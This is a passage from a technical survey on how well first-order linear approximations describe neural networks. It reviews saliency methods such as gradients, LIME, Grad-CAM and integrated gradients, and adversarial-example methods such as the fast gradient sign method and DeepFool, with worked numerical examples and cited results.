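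The estimate is exact for a ReLU network without bias terms, even though the image is far from zero. Shrinking the input towards zero shrinks every unit's input by the same factor, so no unit switches on or off along the way, and f(x) equals ∇f(x)·x. Most networks do have bias terms, so their units can switch on or off between the image and zero.

### LIME and Grad-CAM

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs instead of differentiating the network. LIME describes an input by a list of ones and zeros, one for each word of a text or each superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels) of an image. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting random words or greying out random patches, and records the probability f that the network gives the class for each copy. It then chooses the linear model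 g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and D is its distance from the original. Copies closer to the original get more weight, and the width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. A limit on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short.

LIME's steps are large, since some copies lose most of their words. Its coefficients describe average effects over those steps, whereas a gradient describes the slope at a single point. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They point out that the error of the fit on the sampled copies can indicate this problem, which a single gradient cannot do. However, explaining one prediction of an image network took them about ten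 minutes, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting procedure itself adds uncertainty to the explanations.

LIME supports the general idea that a linear model can describe a network locally, but not the claim that the gradient at one input predicts the output at another. Its deletions resemble the pairs that Teney and colleagues made by masking image features. For changes of that size, LIME runs the network on the altered inputs instead of extrapolating.

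Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, which are grids of numbers whose positions roughly match positions in the image. For each map A^k, it computes a weight α_k from the gradient of the class score with respect to that map. The heatmap is ReLU(Σ α_k A^k). *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes each weight as a "partial linearization" of the network downstream of A. The method does not linearize the earlier layers, which may contain most of the non-linearity.

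Grad-CAM relies on the assumption that a position in the feature map corresponds to the same position in the image. Mucsányi and colleagues call this "a huge leap of trust" in the case of CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, although they think it roughly holds for convolutional networks. Grad-CAM is a close precedent for gradient supervision because Teney and colleagues also use the outputs of pretrained encoders as their inputs, and so linearise only the layers after the encoder.

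### Saturation

A gradient can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a network with one ReLU unit,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, but setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Plain gradients therefore violate an axiom the paper proposes, called sensitivity: if an input differs from a reference input in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature should get a non-zero score.

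Redundant evidence has the same effect. Suppose the output is min(1, x₁ + x₂) and both features are present, with x₁ = x₂ = 1. Either feature alone would give an output of 1, so both gradients are zero and a saliency map is blank. LIME's coefficients depend on the width of its weighting kernel. If LIME fits all four combinations of present and absent features with equal weight, each feature gets a coefficient of 0.5. If removing one feature cuts a copy's weight to 0.1 and removing both cuts it to 0.01, each coefficient falls to 0.09. As the fit becomes more local, the coefficients approach the uninformative zero gradient.

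In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image network. They took thirty random images, scaled the pixel values from zero up to their full size and recorded the output along the way. The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, and for most of them at about 20% of full brightness. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too, so the effect isn't due only to softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities and squashes large values.

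In one example, the network classified a photograph as a reflex camera with probability 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966, so the pixels highlighted there were not necessary for the prediction.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that gradients saturate only after the network has learned the relevant features well enough to place the input far from the boundary. If this hypothesis is right, being near the boundary helps the linear approximation independently of the length of the step. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, found a similar pattern when they trained 50 classifiers on images of handwritten digits and used a generative model to move gradually from one digit to another. The probability of the second digit stayed near 0, rose steeply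 and then stayed near 1. They attribute the steepness partly to the usual classification loss, which rewards confident outputs on both sides of the boundary.

On such a curve the gradient is larger near the boundary, so it is more informative about direction, but it is inaccurate over longer distances. The sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 at a logit of 0, so the linear estimate of the rise in probability from there to a logit of 4 is 1.0, while the true rise is 0.48.

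### Averaging gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to use the gradients at many points between the input x and a baseline u, which is a reference input such as a black image. Integrated gradients give coordinate i the score

(xᵢ − uᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(u + α(x − u)) dα.

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from u to x. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores of all coordinates add up to exactly f(x) − f(u). For the single ReLU unit, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), each feature gets 0.5.

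In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m short steps. If it uses the gradient at the start of each step, the earlier bound on the error of a single gradient, ½·L·‖x − u‖², shrinks by a factor of m. A single gradient is not reliable over the whole distance, so the method uses several first-order approximations, each of which has to be accurate over only a small part of the path. Averaging the gradients at the two members of a counterfactual pair, as the previous section proposed, is a crude version of the same sum.

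A single gradient can get the size of a change wrong and still divide it among the coordinates in the right proportions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives integrated gradients for a one-layer network, f(x) = H(w·x), and the score of coordinate i is proportional to wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ), as it is for a single gradient. In the earlier example with logits of −4 and +4, the scores from integrated gradients sum to the full rise of 0.96 and those from the gradient at one end sum to only 0.14, but each coordinate's share of the total is the same. In deeper networks, the direction of the gradient can also change along the path, and then the shares differ too.

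To compare the two methods on GoogLeNet, Sundararajan and colleagues removed the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels (about 10%) from each of 150 images, 100 at a time. The class score fell further when they used integrated gradients to choose the pixels. They caution that the altered images often look unnatural, so part of the fall may not be due to losing important evidence.

Integrated gradients also depend on the baseline. A pixel with the same value as the baseline gets a score of zero regardless of its role in the prediction, so with a black baseline the black parts of an object disappear from the heatmap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that several sets of axioms uniquely determine integrated gradients, but each set fixes the type of method and the path in advance. For an input in a counterfactual pair, the other member is a natural baseline, and the integral then explains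 why the network's outputs for the two differ.

### Linearising at the boundary

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, had already proposed expanding a classifier around a point x₀ on its boundary, where f(x₀) = 0. The constant term then vanishes, so the first-order terms add up to approximately f(x). They choose a point on the boundary because the classifier is most uncertain there, which makes it a meaningful reference for explaining a decision. They choose one close to x to keep the remainder small.

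For the circle, expanding at the boundary instead does not make the approximation more accurate. The nearest boundary point to (0.5, 0) is (1, 0). Expanding at (0.5, 0) gives a logit of −0.25 at (1, 0), where the true value is 0. Expanding at (1, 0) gives a logit of −1.0 at (0.5, 0), where the true value is −0.75. Both errors are 0.25 because the curvature is the same everywhere and both expansions cover the same distance.

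Montavon and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a small network that outputs 100 if an image contains a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 and 0 if it doesn't. They expanded at the nearest point where the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value. The first-order terms left out a large part of the score. The approximation could only underestimate the score because the network's output is a sum of ReLU units, which is a convex function, and the tangent plane of a convex function never lies above it.

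Finding a suitable boundary point is also difficult. Bach and colleagues suggest searching along the line between x and an example that the classifier puts in the other class, which a counterfactual pair provides if the network separates the pair. They warn that such lines can leave the region of realistic images, and that the nearest boundary point may look identical to x, so a person would learn nothing from the difference between the two.

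Montavon and colleagues' own solution, deep Taylor decomposition, applies a separate Taylor expansion at each layer. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) argues that the point of expansion must lie in the same linear region as the input, and reports that in a small network it often did not. It also proves that the method can justify any explanation if the points of expansion may vary with the input. An expansion can be accurate without staying in the same linear region, but the method then has no theoretical guarantee. Its supporters had cited its theoretical basis as a reason to trust it.

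Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, make the most direct case for linearising at the boundary. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, and they regard this direction as the only faithful explanation of the decision. In a ReLU network, the gradient at x is perpendicular to the boundary that would exist if the linear function in x's region applied everywhere. The real boundary may lie in another region and have a different orientation. They therefore compute the gradient at the nearest boundary point they can find, and in a second method they use that point as the baseline for integrated gradients.

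The comparison of these methods used 1,500 photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object. One network was trained normally, and the other, a robust network, was trained on adversarially altered images. In the table, "overlap" is the area shared by the box and the positively scored pixels, divided by the total area they cover. "Inside" is the share of the total positive score that falls in the box.

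| Explanation | Standard: overlap | Standard: inside | Robust: overlap | Robust: inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the boundary | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients from the boundary | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

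Computing a single gradient at the boundary instead of at the image made no difference to either measure. Averaging gradients along the path from the boundary to the image helped, and it worked better than averaging along the much longer path from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that an explanation should combine several nearby pieces of the boundary rather than use just one.

The second method also did better than the plain gradient on the share of scores inside the box that are positive (0.87 against 0.50 on the standard network). Some of this advantage is probably built into the method, regardless of whether the pixels matter. Montavon and colleagues point out that, for a smooth function, the gradient at the nearest boundary point is parallel to the difference between that point and the input, so their coordinate-by-coordinate product is never negative.

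The experiment has two limitations. The search found a boundary point for only 72.1% of images on the standard network, and for the rest the "boundary" gradient came from wherever the search stopped. The boxes also mark where the object is, which may not be the part of the image the network uses.

On the standard network, the plain gradient located the object better in images where it differed less from the boundary gradient, with correlations of 0.40 for overlap and 0.46 for the share inside the box. This result favours the boundary gradient, but that gradient did not beat the plain one on average, as a better explanation should have. It seems more likely that both gradients work better where the network is smoother.

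### Explanations that change between neighbouring inputs

If the gradient changes quickly, two images that look the same to a person can get different heatmaps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites studies that deliberately produced such differences by making imperceptible changes to an image.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the gradient changes over a short distance. On the standard network, the boundary point was 0.55 from the image on average. If that distance is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, each colour value changes by about a third of one brightness level out of 256. The gradients at the image and the boundary point differed by 8.48 on average. On the robust network, the boundary was almost five times as far away, at 2.62, but the gradients differed by only 0.41. Dividing the averages gives a gradient change of about 15 per unit of distance for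 the standard network and 0.16 for the robust one.

However, these figures are not relative to the length of the gradient, so they don't show which network is closer to linear. Angles between gradients don't depend on length, and a later section reports some.

Wang and colleagues offer two remedies. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradients at the input and at a boundary point r away differ by at most λ·r. Robust training lowers λ in practice. It also moves the boundary further away, which increases r and loosens the bound, but in this experiment the reduction in λ had a much larger effect.

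The other remedy, SmoothGrad, doesn't change the network but averages its gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. For a one-layer network, Wang and colleagues derive an approximate bound on the difference between the smoothed gradients at the input and at the boundary. The bound is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. In a test on 500 images with a 50-layer network, the difference also shrank as the noise increased. Averaging gradients that point in different directions also produces a shorter gradient, so this result has the same problem of scale.

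SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which gives exactly the gradient of the network's average output over those copies. It therefore explains a smoothed version of the network. A user may want that explanation, but it isn't evidence that the original network is nearly linear around the input. Robust training similarly gives a more stable explanation of a different network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with a filter that smooths the network's internal feature maps, and evaluates plain and integrated gradients on the resulting network.

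### Evaluations in 2026

Researchers still use all of these methods. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that a few backward passes are enough for a heatmap, which makes gradients useful for quick inspection and debugging. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes plain gradients, SmoothGrad with 64 noisy copies and integrated gradients with 64 steps among its standard explanations. The settings for these methods were chosen by looking at examples, without optimising any measure of quality.

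Researchers have not settled how faithful the heatmaps are. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, which uses breast MRI scans as its test case, reviews the evidence. Some saliency methods give much the same map after random changes to the network's weights or training labels. When researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the network, several methods did little better than a random ranking of pixels. Later work found that filling the removed pixels with a fixed value can distort such tests. The results also depend on the size of the patches removed, what replaces them, and whether the test measures the probability of the predicted class or of the correct one. The wide use of gradients in explanation is therefore weak evidence that first-order approximations are accurate, even for ranking pixels.

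## Generating adversarial examples with a linear approximation

Teney and colleagues cite adversarial examples as their second precedent. An attack tests a linear approximation more directly than a heatmap does, because the attacker can run the network on the altered image and see whether the label changes. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image made accurate networks misclassify it. They found these changes with a slow numerical search and suspected that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks caused the errors. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued instead that the networks are too linear, and they replaced the search with a single gradient computation.

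### The fast gradient sign method

Take a linear score w·x and an attacker who may change each coordinate by at most ε. Changing coordinate i by ηᵢ moves the score by wᵢηᵢ. This is at most ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker reaches by setting ηᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). Over all coordinates, the score moves by

w·η = ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε·m·n,

where n is the number of coordinates and m is the average absolute weight. The limit ε doesn't depend on n, so in a large image many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score.

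A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, one brightness level of an 8-bit image is 1/255. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, moving every value one level in the direction that lowers the score changes it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. If the score is a logit, that is enough to lower the probability from 95% to 5%. If the attacker picked the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical change would be about 0.015, smaller by a factor of √150,528 ≈ 388. On a 784-pixel digit with the same average weight, the attack would change the score by only 0.03, even with the best directions.

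For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient in place of the weights:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the training loss for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one backward pass and gives the most damaging change exactly if the logits of a two-class model are linear in the input. For other models it relies on the first-order approximation.

The table gives the results on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A softmax classifier has linear logits. A maxout network is a deep network whose units output the largest of several linear functions. An RBF (radial basis function) network is confident only close to stored templates.

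| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate after the step | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The changes to MNIST images are visible, but people can still read the digits. Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.25 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 7, roughly a thousand times the distance that Hanin and Rolnick measured to the nearest edge of a linear region in their own MNIST networks. If maxout networks have regions of similar size, the gradient in one region gave a useful direction across many others. Much smaller changes can be enough on larger photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's label for one photograph with ε = 0.007, about one brightness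 level on that network's input scale.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also plots the ten logits of a maxout network for one digit as ε varies, and calls the curves "conspicuously piecewise linear". Any maxout network gives piecewise linear curves along a straight line, because its units are piecewise linear. The plot is informative because the pieces are long enough to see. It supports near-linearity over long stretches, but only for one image and one direction. Even with long pieces, a bend between two of them can make the slope at the image a poor guide to the logits further out.

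### Repeating the linear step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest change that flips the label. They turned the linear estimate of the margin, |z|/‖∇z‖, into a step. From the current point x, DeepFool moves to

x − z(x)·∇z(x) / ‖∇z(x)‖²,

the nearest point at which the tangent plane reaches zero. If the label hasn't changed there, it computes a new gradient and takes another step. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class and moves towards the nearest. The two-class version is Newton's method for finding a root, applied to a function of many variables.

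On the circle from the first section, DeepFool starting at (1.5, 0) moves to 1.083, then to 1.003, then to 1.000005. Each step is shorter than the last, so the linear estimate improves. But the points never cross the boundary from this side, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 at the end. From (0.5, 0), the first step goes to (1.25, 0), well past the boundary. The label has changed, so the method stops and gives a margin of about 0.75, when the true value is 0.5.

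On a network that was exactly linear, one step and the extra 2% would always be enough. DeepFool typically flipped the label in fewer than three steps. The need to repeat at all shows that the first linear estimate was too short for some images, though the small number of repeats suggests that it was seldom far too short. The count can't reveal estimates that were too long, because the method stops as soon as the label changes. A low count therefore doesn't establish that the estimated margins were accurate. (A later section uses DeepFool as a yardstick for margins.)

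Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the size of these changes with the size of those produced by the fast gradient sign method. The first two columns of numbers give the average length of the change divided by the length of the image. The last two use the largest change to any coordinate, divided by the image's largest value.

| Network and images | DeepFool, length | Gradient sign, length | DeepFool, largest change | Gradient sign, largest change |
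|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 100% | 10% | 26% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% | 39% | 4% | 11% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | – | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | – | – |

The single sign step is 3.5 to 25 times as large when measured by length. Only part of this gap can come from curvature. The sign method is designed to keep the largest coordinate change small, and the ratio falls to between 1.9 and 3 by that measure. The comparison also used a single ε for each dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, so images near the boundary were changed much more than necessary. This would produce a gap even for an exactly linear classifier if its margins varied between images.

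### Why one step is enough in random networks

Four theoretical papers explain why such small steps work for networks with random weights. The argument is simplest for a linear function. Let the image x have d coordinates and length √d, so that a typical coordinate is about 1 in size, and let w have length 1 and a random direction. The score w·x is typically about 1 in size. A step of length |w·x| along w or −w, depending on the score's sign, brings the score to zero. This step is about 1/√d of the image's length, which is about 0.26% for 150,528 coordinates.

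Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that many random ReLU networks are vulnerable at this distance, up to logarithmic factors. Both Bubeck and colleagues and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* showed that a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in a wider range of networks. Montanari and Wu (2022) then removed the upper limit on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Each result holds with high probability for a fixed input when the network is large.

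| Theorem | Random networks covered | Attack | What the proof controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth, each layer much narrower than the one before | Many tiny gradient steps | The gradient's length stays above a minimum |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, with smooth units or with more ReLU units than inputs | One gradient step | The whole gradient barely changes nearby |
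| *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* | ReLU, fixed depth, no layer extremely narrow compared with the widest | One gradient step | The whole gradient barely changes nearby |
| Montanari and Wu | General units, any large width | One gradient step | The output is nearly linear along the gradient |

The first proof needs the least linearity. Daniely and Schacham show that few of the clearly active units switch off within a short distance of the input, and that the units that stay on keep the gradient's length above a fixed minimum. An attacker who keeps following the gradient therefore lowers the score by at least a fixed amount per unit of distance, and eventually changes its sign. This argument holds even if the gradient changes direction along the way, so the theorem doesn't imply that the first gradient predicts the output at the end of the path.

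Bubeck and colleagues show that the gradient stays nearly the same. For smooth units, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, while the gradient's length is of order 1. The remainder after a step of length 1 is therefore much smaller than the predicted change.

ReLU units have no Hessian to bound, so the proof relies on counting the units that switch on or off. For an image with 150,528 coordinates, a fixed step of length 1 at right angles to the image turns the input by about 1/388 of a radian. A unit with random weights then switches with a probability of about 1/(388π), or 0.08%, so about 80,000 units would switch in a layer of 100 million. Each switch adds or removes a small vector in the gradient, and these vectors mostly cancel because their directions and signs are random. Their sum has a length of about 0.03, while the gradient has a length of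 about 0.7, so the gradient changes by only about 4%.

The full proof has to cover every nearby step at once, including steps that depend on the weights, and its bounds are looser. In experiments on networks with one hidden layer, a step along the gradient changed the sign of the output for every sample once the input and the hidden layer both had more than about 50 dimensions. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes.

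*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* splits the change in the gradient into one term for each layer whose units switch on or off, then bounds each term. It also proves that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of the number of inputs, a random network computes an almost constant function, so no small step changes the sign of its output.

Montanari and Wu use the fact that the gradient at x depends on the random weights only through a few projections of them. The rest of the weights act like fresh random numbers, so they can work out how the outputs before and after the step vary together. They prove near-linearity only along the gradient, which is enough for an attack but leaves out most of the directions in which two members of a counterfactual pair could differ.

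All four theorems assume random weights, as in a network before training. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* leaves to future work the question of whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Montanari and Wu cite one result for trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it covers training sets of at most √d examples, or 388 for the image above.

Measurements on trained networks give some indirect support. The random-weight argument suggests relative distances of about 3.6% for MNIST, 1.8% for CIFAR-10 and 0.26% for ImageNet, while DeepFool's changes were 11–20%, 2.3–3.0% and 0.19–0.27% respectively. The agreement is close for photographs but poor for digits, where DeepFool's changes were three to six times as large as suggested. Daniely and Schacham trained networks to separate odd from even digits and used gradient descent to find adversarial examples for most images,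 a few units away from inputs of length 28. But all these results measure distance to the boundary, and a strongly curved network could have a boundary just as close.

### The dispute over the cause

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces "is sufficient to cause adversarial examples", which is a stronger conclusion than that linear steps work. Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised three objections in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

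The change w·η grows in proportion to the number of coordinates n, but if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so does the score w·x, and the ratio between them stays the same. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then with the images enlarged to 200 × 200. Fooling the classifier on 99% of test digits took a step of length 4.6 in the small images and 31 in the large ones. Both steps amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool with over fifty times as many dimensions.

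This objection and the random-network theorems rest on different assumptions about the score. For a linear classifier without a constant term, the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the image is

|w·x| / (‖w‖·‖x‖),

which is the absolute cosine of the angle between the weights and the image. Enlarging a digit copies each pixel many times and leaves the cosine almost unchanged. If the weights have a random direction, positive and negative terms in w·x mostly cancel, and the cosine shrinks as 1/√n. High dimension therefore makes a classifier vulnerable only if its score grows more slowly than the largest change an attacker can make. DeepFool's much smaller relative changes on ImageNet fit this condition, but those networks also solve a harder task, so image size may not be the reason.

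Another objection to the claim that linearity in many dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples is that some linear classifiers have none. Tanay and Griffin made two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half was random noise in both, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the margin, and it gave almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to the pixels on the right. Changing an image from the black class along the classifier's gradient turns the right half grey at the boundary and then white. A person would see the class change too, so the altered image belongs to the other class and is not an adversarial example. This disproves the claim of sufficiency, but not the weaker claim, also in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper, that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples.

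Tanay and Griffin also point out that the changes that fool a linear digit classifier are visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet are faint and look like noise.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a boundary can lie very close to the data if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another, and the boundary tilts from 9 to 81 degrees along the second. The tilt changes only 0.2% of the classifications but reduces the typical distance to the boundary by about 84%. To produce such a tilt, they replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white task with pure noise and trained a support vector machine to fit every image. Its weights were then 87 degrees from the difference between the class averages, and it was fooled by barely visible, noise-like changes similar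 to those that fool GoogLeNet.

That classifier is still linear, so the tilting explanation is compatible with first-order approximations and works with a perfectly flat boundary. The only disagreement is over why the boundary is so close. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks overfit through a non-linear version of tilting, but they did not test this on a deep network. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) builds on the same idea and conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

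Goodfellow and colleagues' best evidence that deep networks resemble linear ones is that different models make the same mistakes. They made adversarial digits for a maxout network and tested a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network on them. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. They also observed that wrong answers persist over wide ranges of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the older idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets. But agreement on the wrong class shows only that two models respond similarly to a large step, and doesn't give the size of the Taylor remainder in either.

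Montanari and Wu discuss two other explanations for adversarial examples. The first is that, for some distributions of inputs, geometry alone guarantees that most points lie near any boundary that splits them into two sizeable classes. This accounts for adversarial examples in any classifier, linear or not, but it doesn't explain why one gradient step finds them. The second is that classifiers may rely on features that predict the label well but that an imperceptible change to the input can alter. Montanari and Wu note that this explanation is compatible with approximate linearity.

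### Correct signs and accurate values

Suppose the network classifies an image correctly with a logit z > 0, and the first-order approximation predicts that an attack will lower the logit by G. The true logit after the attack is z − G + R, where R is the remainder. The label flips if

R < G − z.

With a logit of z = 2 and a predicted drop of G = 5.9, the attack works as long as the remainder raises the logit by less than 3.9. It therefore succeeds even if the true drop is only about a third of the predicted one. It also succeeds if the true drop is ten times the predicted one, because a remainder that lowers the logit further helps the attacker. A high success rate shows that the gradient usually gives the correct sign and that the remainder seldom cancels most of the predicted drop, but it is weak evidence that the approximation predicts the logit's value accurately.

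Failed attacks can be more informative than successful ones. On a classifier with linear logits, a large enough gradient sign step always causes an error, because the logit of at least one wrong class keeps rising relative to that of the correct class as ε grows. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets the method could not fool the network on every image, even with a very large ε. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports similar behaviour on ImageNet, where the error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε ranged from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Attackers normally clip the altered pixels to the valid range, which weakens large steps and may explain part of this plateau. The rest suggests that the linear approximation at the original image becomes inaccurate well before the end of the longer steps.

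Near-linearity over the full distance of an attack can't explain why networks trained to resist single-step attacks remain vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a maxout network's error rate on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by including such examples in training. According to Bubeck and colleagues, Madry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way still fail against attacks that take several gradient steps. Adversarial examples were still nearby, but a single step from the original image no longer found them reliably.

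An iterated attack is still a first-order method, but it recomputes the gradient after each short step, so each approximation has to hold over only part of the distance, as in integrated gradients. It can succeed even if the network is close to linear over short distances and curved over longer ones. The success of an attack whose step length can be chosen freely therefore doesn't show whether the network is close to linear over the distance between the two members of a counterfactual pair.

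The direction of the change also matters, because a person editing an image or a review doesn't aim for the largest predicted change, as an attacker does. Suppose the gradient changes by at most 4% of its length over the gap, as in the estimate for the random network. The error in the predicted change is then at most 4% of ‖∇z‖·‖δ‖, while the predicted change is ‖∇z‖·‖δ‖·cos θ. The relative error is therefore at most 4% along the gradient and at most 8% at 60 degrees to it. For a random direction in 150,528 dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/388, and the error could be fifteen times the predicted change. So even a network that is very close to linear by an attacker's standard could give a useless estimate for a badly aligned pair. Gradient supervision rewards a larger cos θ on its training pairs, so if it succeeds, the difference between the two inputs in each pair becomes more like a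 step an attacker would choose.

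## Expanding the logit, the probability or the loss

The fast gradient sign method linearises the training loss, LIME fits a linear model to the probability, and DeepFool linearises the logits. Teney and colleagues expand the network's output, which is a probability in their sentiment classifier, but they differentiate the logits if the network ends in a softmax. These quantities curve in different places, so whether being near the boundary makes a linear approximation more accurate depends on which one is expanded.

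### Three outputs of the same network

Suppose the logit is exactly linear in the input and the two members of a pair have logits of +0.5 and −0.5. The cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The table shows how each output changes from the first member to the second, with the label fixed at the network's prediction for the first.

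| Output | At +0.5 | At −0.5 | True change | Linear estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.500 | −0.500 | −1.000 | −1.000 | none |
| Probability | 0.622 | 0.378 | −0.245 | −0.235 | 4% |
| Loss | 0.474 | 0.974 | +0.500 | +0.378 | 24% |

The logit is linear, so all the error comes from the functions applied to it. The sigmoid has slope p(1−p) and second derivative p(1−p)(1−2p), which is zero at the boundary, where p = 0.5. Over this step its slope rises from 0.235 to 0.250 and falls back to 0.235, so it stays close to its starting value. The loss has slope −(1−p) and second derivative p(1−p), which is largest at the boundary, and over the same step its slope steepens steadily from −0.378 to −0.622.

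However, the loss's relative error does not peak at the boundary, because the loss's slope varies too. Dividing the second derivative by the slope, as Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues do in their normalised curvature, gives |1−2p| for the probability and p for the loss. The probability's ratio is 0 at the boundary and approaches 1 far from it on either side. The loss's ratio rises from 0 where the network is confidently wrong, through 0.5 at the boundary, to 1 where it is confidently right. The next table shows the effect of lowering the logit by 1 from three starting points.

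| Logits | Change in probability | Estimate | Error | Change in loss | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4.5 to +3.5 | −0.0183 | −0.0109 | 41% | 0.0187 | 0.0110 | 41% |
| +0.5 to −0.5 | −0.245 | −0.235 | 4% | 0.500 | 0.378 | 24% |
| −3.5 to −4.5 | −0.0183 | −0.0285 | 55% | 0.981 | 0.971 | 1% |

The first-order estimate of the probability is by far the most accurate for the step across the boundary. For the loss, the relative error near the boundary is smaller than where the model is confidently right, but larger than where it is confidently wrong. The absolute error in the loss is largest at the boundary, at 0.122.

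Two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can both be far from it. The earlier pair, at −4 and +4, was too far apart for the Taylor series to converge. *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) derives the general limit. With linear logits, the series for the two-class loss around a logit z converges only for logit changes smaller than √(z² + π²). This limit is smallest on the boundary, where it equals π. Sao studies changes to the weights, but the algebra is the same along a straight line between two inputs. For a pair at +a and −a, the change is 2a, so the series converges if a is below π/√3, or about 1.81. It therefore fails to converge when the network gives each input's predicted class a probability of more than about 86%.

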